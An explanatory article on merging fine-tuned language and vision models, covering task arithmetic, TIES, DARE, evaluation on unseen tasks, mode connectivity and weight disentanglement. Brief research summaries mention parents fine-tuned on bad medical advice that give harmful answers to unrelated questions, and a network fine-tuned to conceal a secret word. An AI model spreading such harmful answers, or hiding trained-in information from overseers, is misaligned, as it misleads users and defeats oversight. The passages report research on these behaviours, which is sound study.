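# Why merged task-specialised models can handle unseen tasks, and when they fail to

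## What is a merged model, and what counts as an unseen task?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. The merge itself involves no further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast merging with an ensemble, which keeps all the networks, runs each of them on every input and combines their answers. A merged model is a single network, so running it takes the same amount of computation as running any one of the original networks.

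Most people merge models to get several skills into one file. But a merged model sometimes also improves on tasks that none of its components was trained for, which is harder to explain. How much such a result means depends on how new the task was and which other models were tested on it.

### Base model, parents and adapters

A large language model has billions of weights, which developers set by training. The network makes predictions on example data, a formula turns its errors into a single number called the loss, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The first and most expensive round, pretraining, uses a huge, general body of text and produces the base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights instead of random numbers and continues the training on narrower data, such as articles paired with summaries.

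A merged model combines several networks fine-tuned from the same base model on different tasks, possibly by different people. Researchers call these networks "experts" or "constituents"; "parent models" is a plainer name. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) distinguishes this setting from an older one in which the networks share a task but start from different random weights. The two settings raise different problems, and only the one with a common base and different tasks matters for transfer to new tasks.

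Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so every task leaves behind another full-size copy of the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that is now very common. A network stores most of its weights in matrices. Their method freezes such a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The layer then uses

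W₀ + BA

in place of W₀. The number r, the rank, is small. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, some of these matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, which makes about 151 million entries. With r = 4, B and A have 98,304 entries between them. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the file to save for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The pair of thin matrices is a LoRA adapter. Their product BA can be added permanently to W₀, so a base model with an adapter can be merged like any other parent. Averaging two such parents exactly requires averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplying the results, introduces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which appear in neither parent.

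### The merging formulas

Write θ₀ for the full list of the base model's weights, and θ₁, θ₂, … θₙ for the weights of n parents. Plain averaging takes the mean at each position in the list:

θₘ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Here θₘ is the merged model. The base model does not appear in the formula, but the average is usually still a working network mainly because the models being averaged all started from that base.

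Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, shifted attention from the weights to the changes in them. They defined the task vector of a parent as its weights minus the base model's weights:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

It records how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning moved every weight. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base model, multiplied by a scale λ that the person doing the merge has to choose:

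θₘ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

One can also subtract a task vector, to weaken a behaviour instead of adding one.

An example with two weights shows the difference between averaging and task arithmetic. Suppose the base model's weights are (1.0, 2.0) and the parents' weights are (1.4, 2.0) and (1.0, 1.6). Fine-tuning changed only the first weight in the first parent and only the second weight in the second, so the task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.4). Averaging the parents gives (1.2, 1.8), which halves each change because the other parent still has the base value for that weight. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 keeps both changes at full strength and gives (1.4, 1.6).

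Setting λ = 0.5 gives (1.2, 1.8) again, because with λ = 1/n the θ₀ terms in the formula cancel and leave the plain average. Averaging is therefore task arithmetic with λ = 1/n. This scale is fairly small when there are many parents. In an average of eight, each parent's changes are multiplied by one eighth.

This example is easy because the two parents changed different weights. If the second parent had instead lowered the first weight to 0.6, the two changes, +0.4 and −0.4, would cancel, and the merged weight would return to its base value of 1.0. If both parents had raised it to 1.4, the merged weight at λ = 1 would be 1.8, further from the base value than in either parent. Interference is the damage that one parent's weight changes do to what another parent learned. In real networks, the parents' changes overlap at a great many weights.

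Two well-known methods alter the task vectors before adding them, to limit interference. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) first sets all but the largest entries of each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total among the surviving entries and averages only the entries with that sign. If the surviving entries for a weight are +0.4 and −0.1, task arithmetic at λ = 1 adds 0.3 to the base weight, while TIES at the same scale discards the −0.1 and adds 0.4.

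DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), removes entries from each task vector at random instead of by size. It sets a share p of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change to each weight the same. At p = 0.9, one entry in ten remains and is multiplied by ten. The resulting vectors overlap in fewer entries and can then be combined using task arithmetic, TIES or any other merging rule.

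### Four things that "unseen" can mean

A task is held-in if at least one parent model was trained on it, and unseen, or held-out, if none was. A test is zero-shot if the model gets no training examples from the task and no tuning on it.

A task the model was trained on does not become unseen because the test examples are new. Any decent test uses examples that were absent from training, and a merged model that passes on new examples of a trained task has only kept a skill. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026), a study of merging in a small multiple-choice model, calls most of its tests "in-family" because the new items came from the same generator and categories as the training data. It counts only public benchmark questions and support tickets written in mixed languages as out-of-family.

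Beyond that minimum, researchers use "unseen" to mean at least four things. The most common is a new dataset or a new type of task, where much depends on how different the new dataset must be. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, a 2021 paper on training one model with many instructions, sets a strict standard. It groups datasets into clusters by type and counts a dataset as unseen only if training included nothing from any cluster it belongs to. Testing entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) therefore requires keeping all entailment datasets out of training. The researchers also removed paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same is so close to judging whether one follows from the other.

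Few merging experiments would meet the strict 2021 rule. To test TIES on new tasks, Yadav and colleagues merged parents trained on seven datasets and tried the result on six others. Three were question-answering sets and two were sentence-completion sets, and the parents had trained on other datasets of both types. Only the sixth task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, was of a new type. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, came closer to meeting the rule. They trained parents on eight categories of task, including summarization and sentiment analysis, and tested on four others: sentence completion, entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, and word meaning. But they trained on paraphrase identification and tested on entailment, a combination the rule forbids.

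A second meaning of "unseen task" is a new combination of elements that the parent models learned separately. Success on such a task is called compositional generalization. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (Tam, Kant and colleagues, 2024) tests this with both language and images. In the language experiment, one parent learned to answer questions in English and another to summarize in Thai, and the merged model then had to answer questions in Thai. The image experiment used 24 categories of object, such as fruit or tools, in six visual styles, such as sketches or clip art. Each parent trained on one category in one style, which left five untried styles per category and 120 new pairings to test. These combinations make a cleaner test than a new dataset because it is clear which parent should supply each element.

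Other problems need two learned steps in sequence. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on facts about who is married to whom and another on facts about where people live. They then asked the combined model where a given person's spouse lives. Blending the two adapters' knowledge helps only if the model uses the answer to the first step as the input to the second. In some versions of the test, the people and places had invented names, such as Zint and Frosk, so that the base model could not know about them beforehand.

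Finally, the target may be an ability that no parent has. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) distinguish the abilities a model was trained for from emergent ones, which appear after fine-tuning without being trained for. In one of their test beds, models read another network's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent had learned to classify that activity, and the other to answer questions about the instructions the network had received. The emergent ability was to extract a secret word that the network being read had been fine-tuned to conceal. This ability was weak in both parents but strong in a model trained on both kinds of data together, a pattern they call superadditive.

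A parent model may already be good at an unseen task, meaning one it never trained on. For example, some of the parents that Zhou and Rodolà merged had trained only on bad medical advice, but they also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A merged model that keeps this behaviour inherited the ability from its parents, even though nobody trained for it.

All of these definitions concern the parents' training, but the base model may also have been trained on a supposedly unseen task. In half of their experiments, Yadav and colleagues started from a version of Google's PaLM-2 that had already been trained to follow a wide range of instructions. They rightly removed their benchmark's tasks from that earlier training, but nobody can remove every trace of those tasks from a model's pretraining data.

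### The comparisons a transfer claim needs

A merged model's score on an unseen task means little without other models' scores for comparison. In an invented example, the merged model scores 53%, the base model 40%, the best single parent 52%, a model trained on all the parents' data together 60%, and a model trained on the task itself 85%.

The merged model is compared first with the base model, to rule out the possibility that the skill was there before any fine-tuning. In the example, the merge gains 13 points over the base model. Yadav and colleagues report scores on unseen tasks as a ratio to the base model's score, so 1 means no change. This ratio can make a merge look more impressive when the base model is weak. Going from 20% to 26% gives 1.3, whereas if the base model already scores 80%, even a perfect score gives only 1.25.

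The 13-point gain shrinks to one point when the merged model is compared with its best single parent. Nearly all of the gain was available without merging, because one parent's training happened to help with the new task and the merged model kept that benefit. To support a claim that merging combines skills, the merged model has to beat its best parent, and a comparison with the base model alone cannot show whether it does. The comparison with the best parent is unfair to the merged model, however, if the experimenter picks that parent by its score on the test itself, since someone choosing a parent in advance would not have that information and could not count on doing as well.

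The main alternative to a merge is a multitask model, trained on all the parents' data at once. If it does as well as the merge on the unseen task, then a broad mix of training data is enough to explain the transfer. The merge may still be worth having, since it needs no access to the data and almost no computation, but the weight arithmetic has not added an ability. In the example, the multitask model is seven points ahead, so the merge did not capture all the benefit available from the data. Khan and colleagues argue that merges should be judged by this comparison. To make it fair, they started their joint model from the same weights as the parents, used the same training settings on the pooled data, and trained it twice to see how much the results varied by chance. The comparison is essential for superadditive abilities, because they are defined by reference to a jointly trained model.

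A model trained on the target task shows roughly what score is achievable. Without it, readers might mistake a small gain for mastery. In the example, the merge gained only 13 of the 45 points that separate the base model from the specialist. Readers might also blame merging for a failure that has another cause. If a model trained directly on the task also does badly, the network may be too small or the test too noisy. In the marriage experiment, Chen and colleagues included an adapter trained on the two-step answers themselves. Because those facts are made up, the adapter can hardly have done more than memorize them. Its score therefore shows that an adapter can store the answers, but not that it can work them out.

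Papers label these comparisons differently, and one label is confusing. Tam and colleagues plot a baseline called "individual-task" models. On held-in tasks these are the parents, but on unseen tasks they are models trained on the unseen task's own data. The unseen-task baseline therefore gives a target but doesn't test whether one parent would have been enough.

### Tuning on the target task

The formula for task arithmetic doesn't specify λ, so Ilharco and colleagues chose it using "held-out validation sets", where "held-out" means that the examples, not the tasks, were kept out of training. If those examples come from the unseen task rather than the parents' own tasks, the choice of λ uses information about the unseen task, and the test is no longer strictly zero-shot.

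Using the new task's data to set coefficients matters more when every parent has its own coefficient. The clearest case is *LoraHub*, a 2023 method for reusing adapters. Given a new task, it combines all the available adapters with coefficients w₁, w₂, … wₙ, measures the result on a few examples of that task, adjusts the coefficients and repeats. The adapters themselves never change, but the examples determine how much each one counts. In the extreme case, the search could set one coefficient to 1 and all the others to 0, which would amount to using the new task's data to pick the best parent. This is few-shot learning, and it is fine as long as the methods it is compared with get the same examples, for instance in the base model's prompt or to choose a single parent. Chen and colleagues object that much of the work on adapters relies on examples from the unseen task, which makes it unclear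 how much of the success is due to the adapters. Their own experiments use only methods that don't need such examples.

Unlabelled data make for a borderline case. Ilharco and colleagues built a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews out of three task vectors:

τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The sentiment labels came only from Amazon reviews. The "text" vectors came from models trained without labels to predict the words of reviews, and one of those models was trained on Yelp reviews. So the classifier was built using Yelp text but no Yelp labels. In the terms above, it is a new pairing of a known task with a known domain, and a fair description would mention the unlabelled text.

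This problem is not hard to avoid. One can tune on the held-in tasks, which Tam and colleagues consider safe because settings that suited those tasks tended to suit the new ones too. One can also fix the settings in advance. Yadav and colleagues give a standard recipe for using TIES without validation data, which keeps the largest 20% of each task vector and sets λ = 1. They developed it on one kind of fine-tuning and then applied it unchanged to another. Another option is plain averaging with equal weights, which has no settings to tune.

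The worst option is to try several settings on the test items and report the best score, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Khan and colleagues tried settings this way, but they mark the results as optimistic and treat them as an upper bound on the score a fresh test would give.

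## Why can the weights of different models be averaged at all?

We would expect averaging two neural networks weight by weight to destroy what both have learned, because each weight's effect depends on all the other weights between the input and the output. A network small enough to check by hand shows how badly averaging can fail.

The example uses ReLU units, a common type that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output. The hidden weights (1, −1) multiply x on its way into the two units, and the output weights (1, −1) multiply what comes out:

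f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

If we list the same two units in the opposite order, the hidden weights and the output weights both become (−1, 1). The network still computes f(x) = x, since the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. But if we average the two networks, every weight is zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, so a network with L such layers has (n!)^L versions that all compute the same function, as Song and Zheng note. For two layers of 100 units, that is more than 10³¹⁵ versions. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights end up with their units in matching orders. The two runs may also learn different features, and reordering the units would not fix that.

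### The loss barrier

To find out whether two networks survive averaging, researchers measure the loss at points along the straight line between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α going from 0 to 1

At α = 0 this is the first network, at α = 1 the second, and at α = ½ the plain average. In the example above, the network at α computes (1 − 2α)²x, so at α = ¼ its output is only a quarter of the correct value.

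The loss barrier is the height of the worst point on the line, compared with the two ends:

barrier = max L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is about zero ("mode" is a term for a trained solution). The formula follows *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which used the error rate as L and treated any barrier under two percentage points as zero. Song and Zheng subtract the loss of the worse network instead of the mean of the two, which gives a smaller barrier unless the two networks have equal loss. If two networks make errors on 10% and 20% of the examples and the worst point between them on 25%, the barrier is 10 points by the first definition and 5 by the second.

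### How much training two networks have to share

By 2018, researchers knew that a curved path of low loss usually joins two trained networks. But the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them, so averaging requires low loss there. Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks have to share to meet this condition. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same data, with the images randomly ordered and distorted differently for each copy. They measured the error at 30 points along the line between the finished copies.

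With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights. That was enough for LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, where the error between the copies rose by less than a percentage point. In every larger network, it rose to the level of random guessing.

Sharing the early part of training changed this. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, copies of the ResNet-20 network became linearly connected if they shared the first 3% of training, and copies of VGG-16 did so after 1.5%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, ResNet-50 needed 20% and Inception-v3 needed 16%. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with full-length training for every copy. The results were indistinguishable. The ImageNet figures are for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 became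 connected later, and Inception-v3 did not become connected at any of the points they tried.

Song and Zheng write that a shared starting point avoids the problem of unit order entirely, because each unit keeps the role it had at the start. This is plausible for pretrained weights. Frankle's copies also started with their units in the same order, but without shared training most of them still ended up separated by a barrier, presumably because units with random weights have no role to keep yet.

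Pretraining is a very long version of this shared phase. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested its effect by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 twice on each of four datasets: chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. For comparison, they trained pairs from random weights on the same data. They generally found no barrier between the fine-tuned models, and some points on the line between them did slightly better than either end. The pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, which were only slightly lower when both networks started from identical random weights.

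The fine-tuned models also ended up closer together. The table gives the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights in each pair.

| Dataset | Two fine-tuned models | Two models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Distance matters because of a standard inequality, which Song and Zheng give for the loss of an average:

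L(average) ≤ ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] + (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K is a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance in the table. If K is the same, the last term is 21 times as large for the clip-art networks trained from scratch as for the fine-tuned ones, because the distance is squared. For the X-ray networks it is only 1.6 times as large, but the from-scratch pair still had a barrier, so distance alone can't be the explanation.

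The X-ray networks differed much more in what they computed. Neyshabur and colleagues compared their internal activity using a similarity measure from 0 to 1. After the first block of layers, the fine-tuned pair scored 0.82 and the from-scratch pair scored 0.009. Reordering the units does not affect this measure, so the from-scratch pair must have differed in more than the order of their units.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) varied the amount of pretraining directly. It pretrained ResNet-50 models on one set of small images (CIFAR-100) and fine-tuned them on another (CIFAR-10), with slight disturbances to make the runs differ. Longer pretraining brought the barriers close to zero, while random starting weights produced larger ones. This is good evidence that shared pretraining is a cause of the connectivity, not just a correlate.

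### Matching units that are out of order

Networks that share no training can sometimes be averaged if their units are first put in matching order. In the two-unit example, swapping the second network's units back makes it identical to the first, so the average computes x again. For real networks, an algorithm searches for the overall pairing that best matches units with similar roles in the two networks. Entezari and colleagues (2022) and *Git Re-Basin* (2023) popularized this approach, and found that after such matching, loss can stay low along the straight line between the weights of independently trained networks.

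Matching the units may still leave a barrier. According to Song and Zheng, the averaged network's activations can have the wrong statistics even when the units line up, and correcting them lowers the barrier further. Crisostomi extends matching from pairs of networks to whole collections, without choosing one as the reference. Models fine-tuned from a common base don't normally need any of this, because their units stay in the same order.

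### From losses to features

Frankle's copies all trained on the same task, but the parents of a merge have trained on different ones, so linear mode connectivity doesn't fit them well. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* that the definition assumes two networks with roughly equal loss on the same data. A translation model may be very bad at summarizing, and the loss on summaries may rise steadily along the line from a summarization parent to a translation parent. Measured from the worse parent's loss, this line has no barrier, even though the model at the midpoint may have lost most of its ability to summarize.

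Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at features, the numbers that a layer outputs for a given input. They found that the features of a weight-averaged model are approximately the average of its parents' features, at every layer ℓ:

f^(ℓ)(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf^(ℓ)(θ₁) + (1 − α)f^(ℓ)(θ₂)

Two networks show cross-task linearity when averaging their weights gives a network whose hidden features are approximately the average of theirs. This fails in the two-unit example. For a positive x, the hidden features of the two networks are (x, 0) and (0, x), which average to (x/2, x/2), but the averaged network's features are (0, 0).

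Why should it hold in a real network, which is far from linear? An even simpler network helps here, one that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that it outputs abx. Suppose fine-tuning has moved two parents from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Both output 1.1x. Their average, (1.05, 1.05), outputs 1.1025x, which is almost the same. But if the parents are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both output x and their average outputs zero. In general the mismatch is

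(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)x / 4

This is a product of two differences, so it becomes tiny when both differences are small.

Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks whose output changes smoothly with the weights. For a plain average,

|f(average) − average of f| ≤ (λ/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² + smaller terms

where λ limits how sharply the output curves as the weights change near a reference point. The "smaller terms" are only small if the parents stay close to that point. For the abx network at x = 1, λ is 1 and the bound is exact: it gives 0.0025 for the nearby parents and 1 for the distant ones. The formula has the same shape as the inequality for the loss, but it concerns the network's output and does not require the parents to be good at the same task.

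### How well cross-task linearity holds

Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers of several sizes and the T5 language model. For inputs from both parents' tasks, they compared the merged model's features with the average of the parents' features. The two had nearly the same direction and about the same length, while the parents' features were usually further apart from each other. This gap matters because two nearly identical vectors would match their average anyway.

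They also tested whether averaged features are useful. Partway through a pretrained vision model, they replaced its features with the average of two parents' features and ran the remaining layers on the result. This hybrid did comparably well on both parents' tasks. When they inserted just one parent's features instead, it could do only that parent's task.

Later measurements on more recent models agree. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on six tasks including code, safety and translation, and found cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98 across the 15 pairs. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and these similarities correspond to angles of about 11 to 22 degrees. In *SyMerge*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) also found that cross-task linearity held well in a widely used vision model.

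The property weakens with less pretraining. Zhou and colleagues varied the pretraining of a small ResNet from 0 to 20 passes through the data, and the match improved with more passes. It also improved when the fine-tuning data was more similar to the pretraining data. Longer fine-tuning had little effect, and so, more surprisingly, did making the two fine-tuning tasks more alike. In these experiments, the match depended more on how the parents related to their common base than on how they related to each other.

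*Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test to Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and translation. The test considers only how the features change from the base model. If a model is linear in this sense, moving its weights 30% of the way from the base to a parent also moves its output features 30% of the way. Nearly all the whole models fell well short of this, but single layers, attention blocks and the other large components (MLPs) came very close when tested separately on the same inputs. The same contrast appeared when the researchers merged two or three parents. They used this finding to calculate separate merging coefficients for each component from 30 examples per task, which worked better than ordinary task arithmetic.

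How can nearly linear layers add up to a model that isn't? Zhu's measurements suggest an answer. He ran the same input through the base model, two models with one task vector each, and the merge of both. At every layer he then computed

merge − first model − second model + base

which is whatever the merge does beyond the sum of the two separate changes. About 70% of this mismatch came from earlier layers, and only about 30% was new. Late in the network, each layer enlarged the mismatch it received by about 8%, a rate at which it would double in nine layers. Even if all the layers' own contributions had pointed in the same direction, they would have added up to only 0.37, whereas the mismatch at the end was 0.97. A test that feeds each layer clean inputs, like the one on Llama-2, leaves out this accumulation.

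### Why connectivity does not predict success on a new task

These results explain why merging fine-tuned models usually gives a working network, but they explain much less about which merges will work well. Zhu found the similarity so uniformly high that it could not explain why one pair of tasks showed twice as much interference as another. Merging models with a common base can still cause merging collapse, a severe loss of the parents' skills. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trace this collapse mainly to the choice of tasks rather than the merging method.

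Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, write that model merging "still lacks a unifying theoretical foundation". Their own theory works one layer at a time. For each layer, they look for merged weights W that keep its outputs close to those of every parent's weights Wₜ, on inputs z from that parent's task:

minimize the sum over t of E‖Wz − Wₜz‖²

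They show that small errors in the layers limit how much the merged model's loss can differ from each parent's. But the inputs z all come from tasks on which a parent was trained, so a merge could satisfy this condition perfectly and still perform badly on other tasks.

Barrier measurements have the same limitation, since researchers normally measure the loss on the data that the networks learned from. Zhou and colleagues also checked cross-task linearity on the parents' own tasks. Suppose, generously, that it holds for a new task as well. Jung and colleagues use it to derive a limit on the merged model's loss. The usual loss for classification is convex in the model's outputs, meaning that the loss of an averaged output is never higher than the average of the losses. So if the merged model's output is the average of its parents' outputs,

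L(merge) ≤ ½L(parent 1) + ½L(parent 2)

on any task. If the parents' losses on the new task are 0.5 and 1.5, the merge's loss is at most 1.0. That rules out a disaster, but it allows the merge to be twice as bad as its best parent.

The merge can also do better than the best parent if the parents make different mistakes. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers. One parent scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one on the first question and 1 point below it on the second, and the other parent does the reverse. Each gets one question right. Averaging their outputs puts the right answer 1 point ahead on both questions. If both parents score the wrong answer higher, the average does too. The outcome depends on how useful the parents already are for the new task and how their errors differ, neither of which can be inferred from a low barrier on their old tasks.

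Some evidence from Jung and colleagues also supports this. Across 20 image tasks, they took the part of a model that turns images into features and attached the final classifier from another task. The better this combination did on a task, the better a merge of the two models tended to do on it, with a correlation of 0.86. Part of that correlation may reflect task difficulty, though, since both would do well on easy tasks. None of the tasks was unseen, because one of the two merged models had trained on the task being tested.

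Neyshabur and colleagues tested averaged models on a style of image that neither original model had trained on. Their photographs, clip art and sketches showed the same 345 kinds of object. They averaged a model fine-tuned on sketches with one fine-tuned on photographs and tested the result on clip art. They also averaged a sketch model with a clip-art model and tested the result on photographs. In these experiments, the averaged models were more accurate than either of the models they combined. This shows transfer between connected models, but the test was fairly easy because only the style was new, and both original models had already learned to name every object in it.

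## Does the additivity of task vectors explain competence on new tasks?

Shared pretraining explains why a merged network still works, but not why it has any particular skill. Task arithmetic is based on the more specific idea that each task vector encodes a skill and that adding the vectors adds the skills. This works fairly well on the parent models' own tasks. Whether it also explains competence on unseen tasks depends on which properties of the models are additive.

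### Adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco and colleagues ran their main tests on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight image datasets: cars, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of satellite photographs, handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). To put easy and hard tasks on one scale, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on it. This normalized accuracy averaged 98.9% when they added two task vectors and 91.2% for the best sum of all eight.

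Subtraction worked too. In ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP versions tested, subtracting a task's vector lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector matched to the task vector's size in every layer lowered accuracy on the target task by about four points, so the vector's direction matters, not just its length.

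The language version of this experiment used GPT-2 Large. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the base model lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before.

### Why the changes add, and why that is not enough

The usual explanation starts from calculus. Near the base weights θ₀, a small change τ in the weights changes a smooth network's output almost in proportion:

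f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)·τ

J(x) lists how strongly the output for input x responds to each weight. For two task vectors,

J(x)·(τ₁ + τ₂) = J(x)·τ₁ + J(x)·τ₂

so the merge changes the output by the sum of what the two parents change separately.

On an input from task 1, however, we want only the first change. The second, J(x)·τ₂, is a side effect of training on task 2, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it is zero.

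A model with two weights shows the problem. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with starting weights (0, 0). This model is exactly linear in its weights, so the formula has no error. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B is to output 1 for the input (0, 1). The task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) solve these tasks, and their sum solves both. If task B's input changes to (1, 1), the vector (0, 1) still solves task B, but the merged weights (1, 1) give 2 instead of 1 because task A's vector also affects this input.

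The two task vectors are at right angles in both versions, so right angles don't prevent interference. Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP's task vectors were nearly orthogonal and speculated that this lets them add with little interference. Song and Zheng likewise treat approximately orthogonal task knowledge as a critical assumption behind addition. But under the linear formula, interference depends on the angle between one task's vector and J(x) on the other task's inputs, and the angle between the two task vectors is at best indirect evidence of that.

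The side effect vanishes when the two tasks' outputs depend on the weights in sufficiently different ways. One training step on an example x′ moves the weights along J(x′), so it changes the output for another input x in proportion to J(x)·J(x′). In the two-weight model, J(x) is x, so the product is 0 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 for (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Crisostomi gives a related account that starts from training. If a parent takes a single step of gradient descent on all of its task's data, its task vector is the negative gradient of its loss, multiplied by the learning rate η. Adding the vectors then gives

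θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ) = θ₀ − λη∇(L₁ + … + Lₙ)

which is exactly one step of joint training on all the tasks. With more steps the merge and the jointly trained model drift apart, by an amount of order η² that depends on the curvature of the losses.

The proof does not cover the small batches and adaptive algorithms that people use in practice. Still, on every task in Crisostomi's experiments, the accumulated update after ten passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the update from the first pass. Merging parent models after one pass also worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. If the account is roughly right, a merge approximates a multitask model and could do better on unseen tasks for the same reason a multitask model does.

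### Real networks are only partly linear

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the linear formula describes CLIP. They replaced the network with the right-hand side of the formula and applied the ordinary task vectors to it. Accuracy would have stayed the same if fine-tuning had remained within the linear range, but it dropped well below that of the real network, both for single parent models and for merges. The nonlinear part of the network therefore contributes to the accuracy of task arithmetic.

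They also tried fine-tuning the linear version itself, which they call fine-tuning in the tangent space. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight tasks in percent, with normalized accuracy in brackets.

| CLIP version | Base model | Ordinary merge | Merge linearized after fine-tuning | Merge of parents fine-tuned in linear form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 (76.5) | 57.1 (81.9) | 76.5 (85.4) |
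| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 (80.0) | 65.0 (85.2) | 81.3 (86.0) |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 85.1 (88.8) | 75.2 (90.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

Tangent-space fine-tuning improved the merges by 3 to 6 points. It also made subtraction more effective. In ViT-B/32, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary task vectors. However, Crisostomi notes that it changes how the parents are trained, so it can't help with models that already exist.

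In the last two columns the outputs add exactly, but the merged models still lose between 6 and 18% of their parents' accuracy. Linearity seems to reduce interference without removing it. Zhou and colleagues point out the same gap in cross-task linearity, which explains adding weights in terms of adding features but leaves it unclear why adding features should produce a model that can do both tasks.

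### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs something else, which they call weight disentanglement: each task vector must change the output only on its own task's inputs. Let D₁, … Dₙ be the sets of inputs that belong to the n tasks, and assume that these sets don't overlap. A network is disentangled if its output splits into separate parts,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + gₙ(x; αₙτₙ)

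where each gₜ is zero for every x outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every x inside any of the sets. The same condition can be written in two lines:

- if x is in Dᵢ, the merged model's output is f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ)
- if x is in none of the sets, the merged model's output is f(x; θ₀)

Disentanglement does not require the parts to be linear in the weights, so the failure of the linear account does not count against it. It also does not require the parents to perform well, since a merge that reproduces a bad parent on that parent's inputs still counts as disentangled.

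To measure how far a real network falls short, they take two tasks and count changed predictions:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁(merge ≠ model 1) + P₂(merge ≠ model 2)

P₁ is the share of task 1's inputs on which the merge and the model θ₀ + α₁τ₁ predict different classes, and P₂ is the corresponding share for task 2. The error ξ is their sum, so if adding the other task's vector changes 4% of the predictions on one task and 6% on the other, ξ is 0.10. In ViT-B/32, ξ was small near the base weights and grew once the scales went above 1, which is consistent with merges usually working best at scales below 1.

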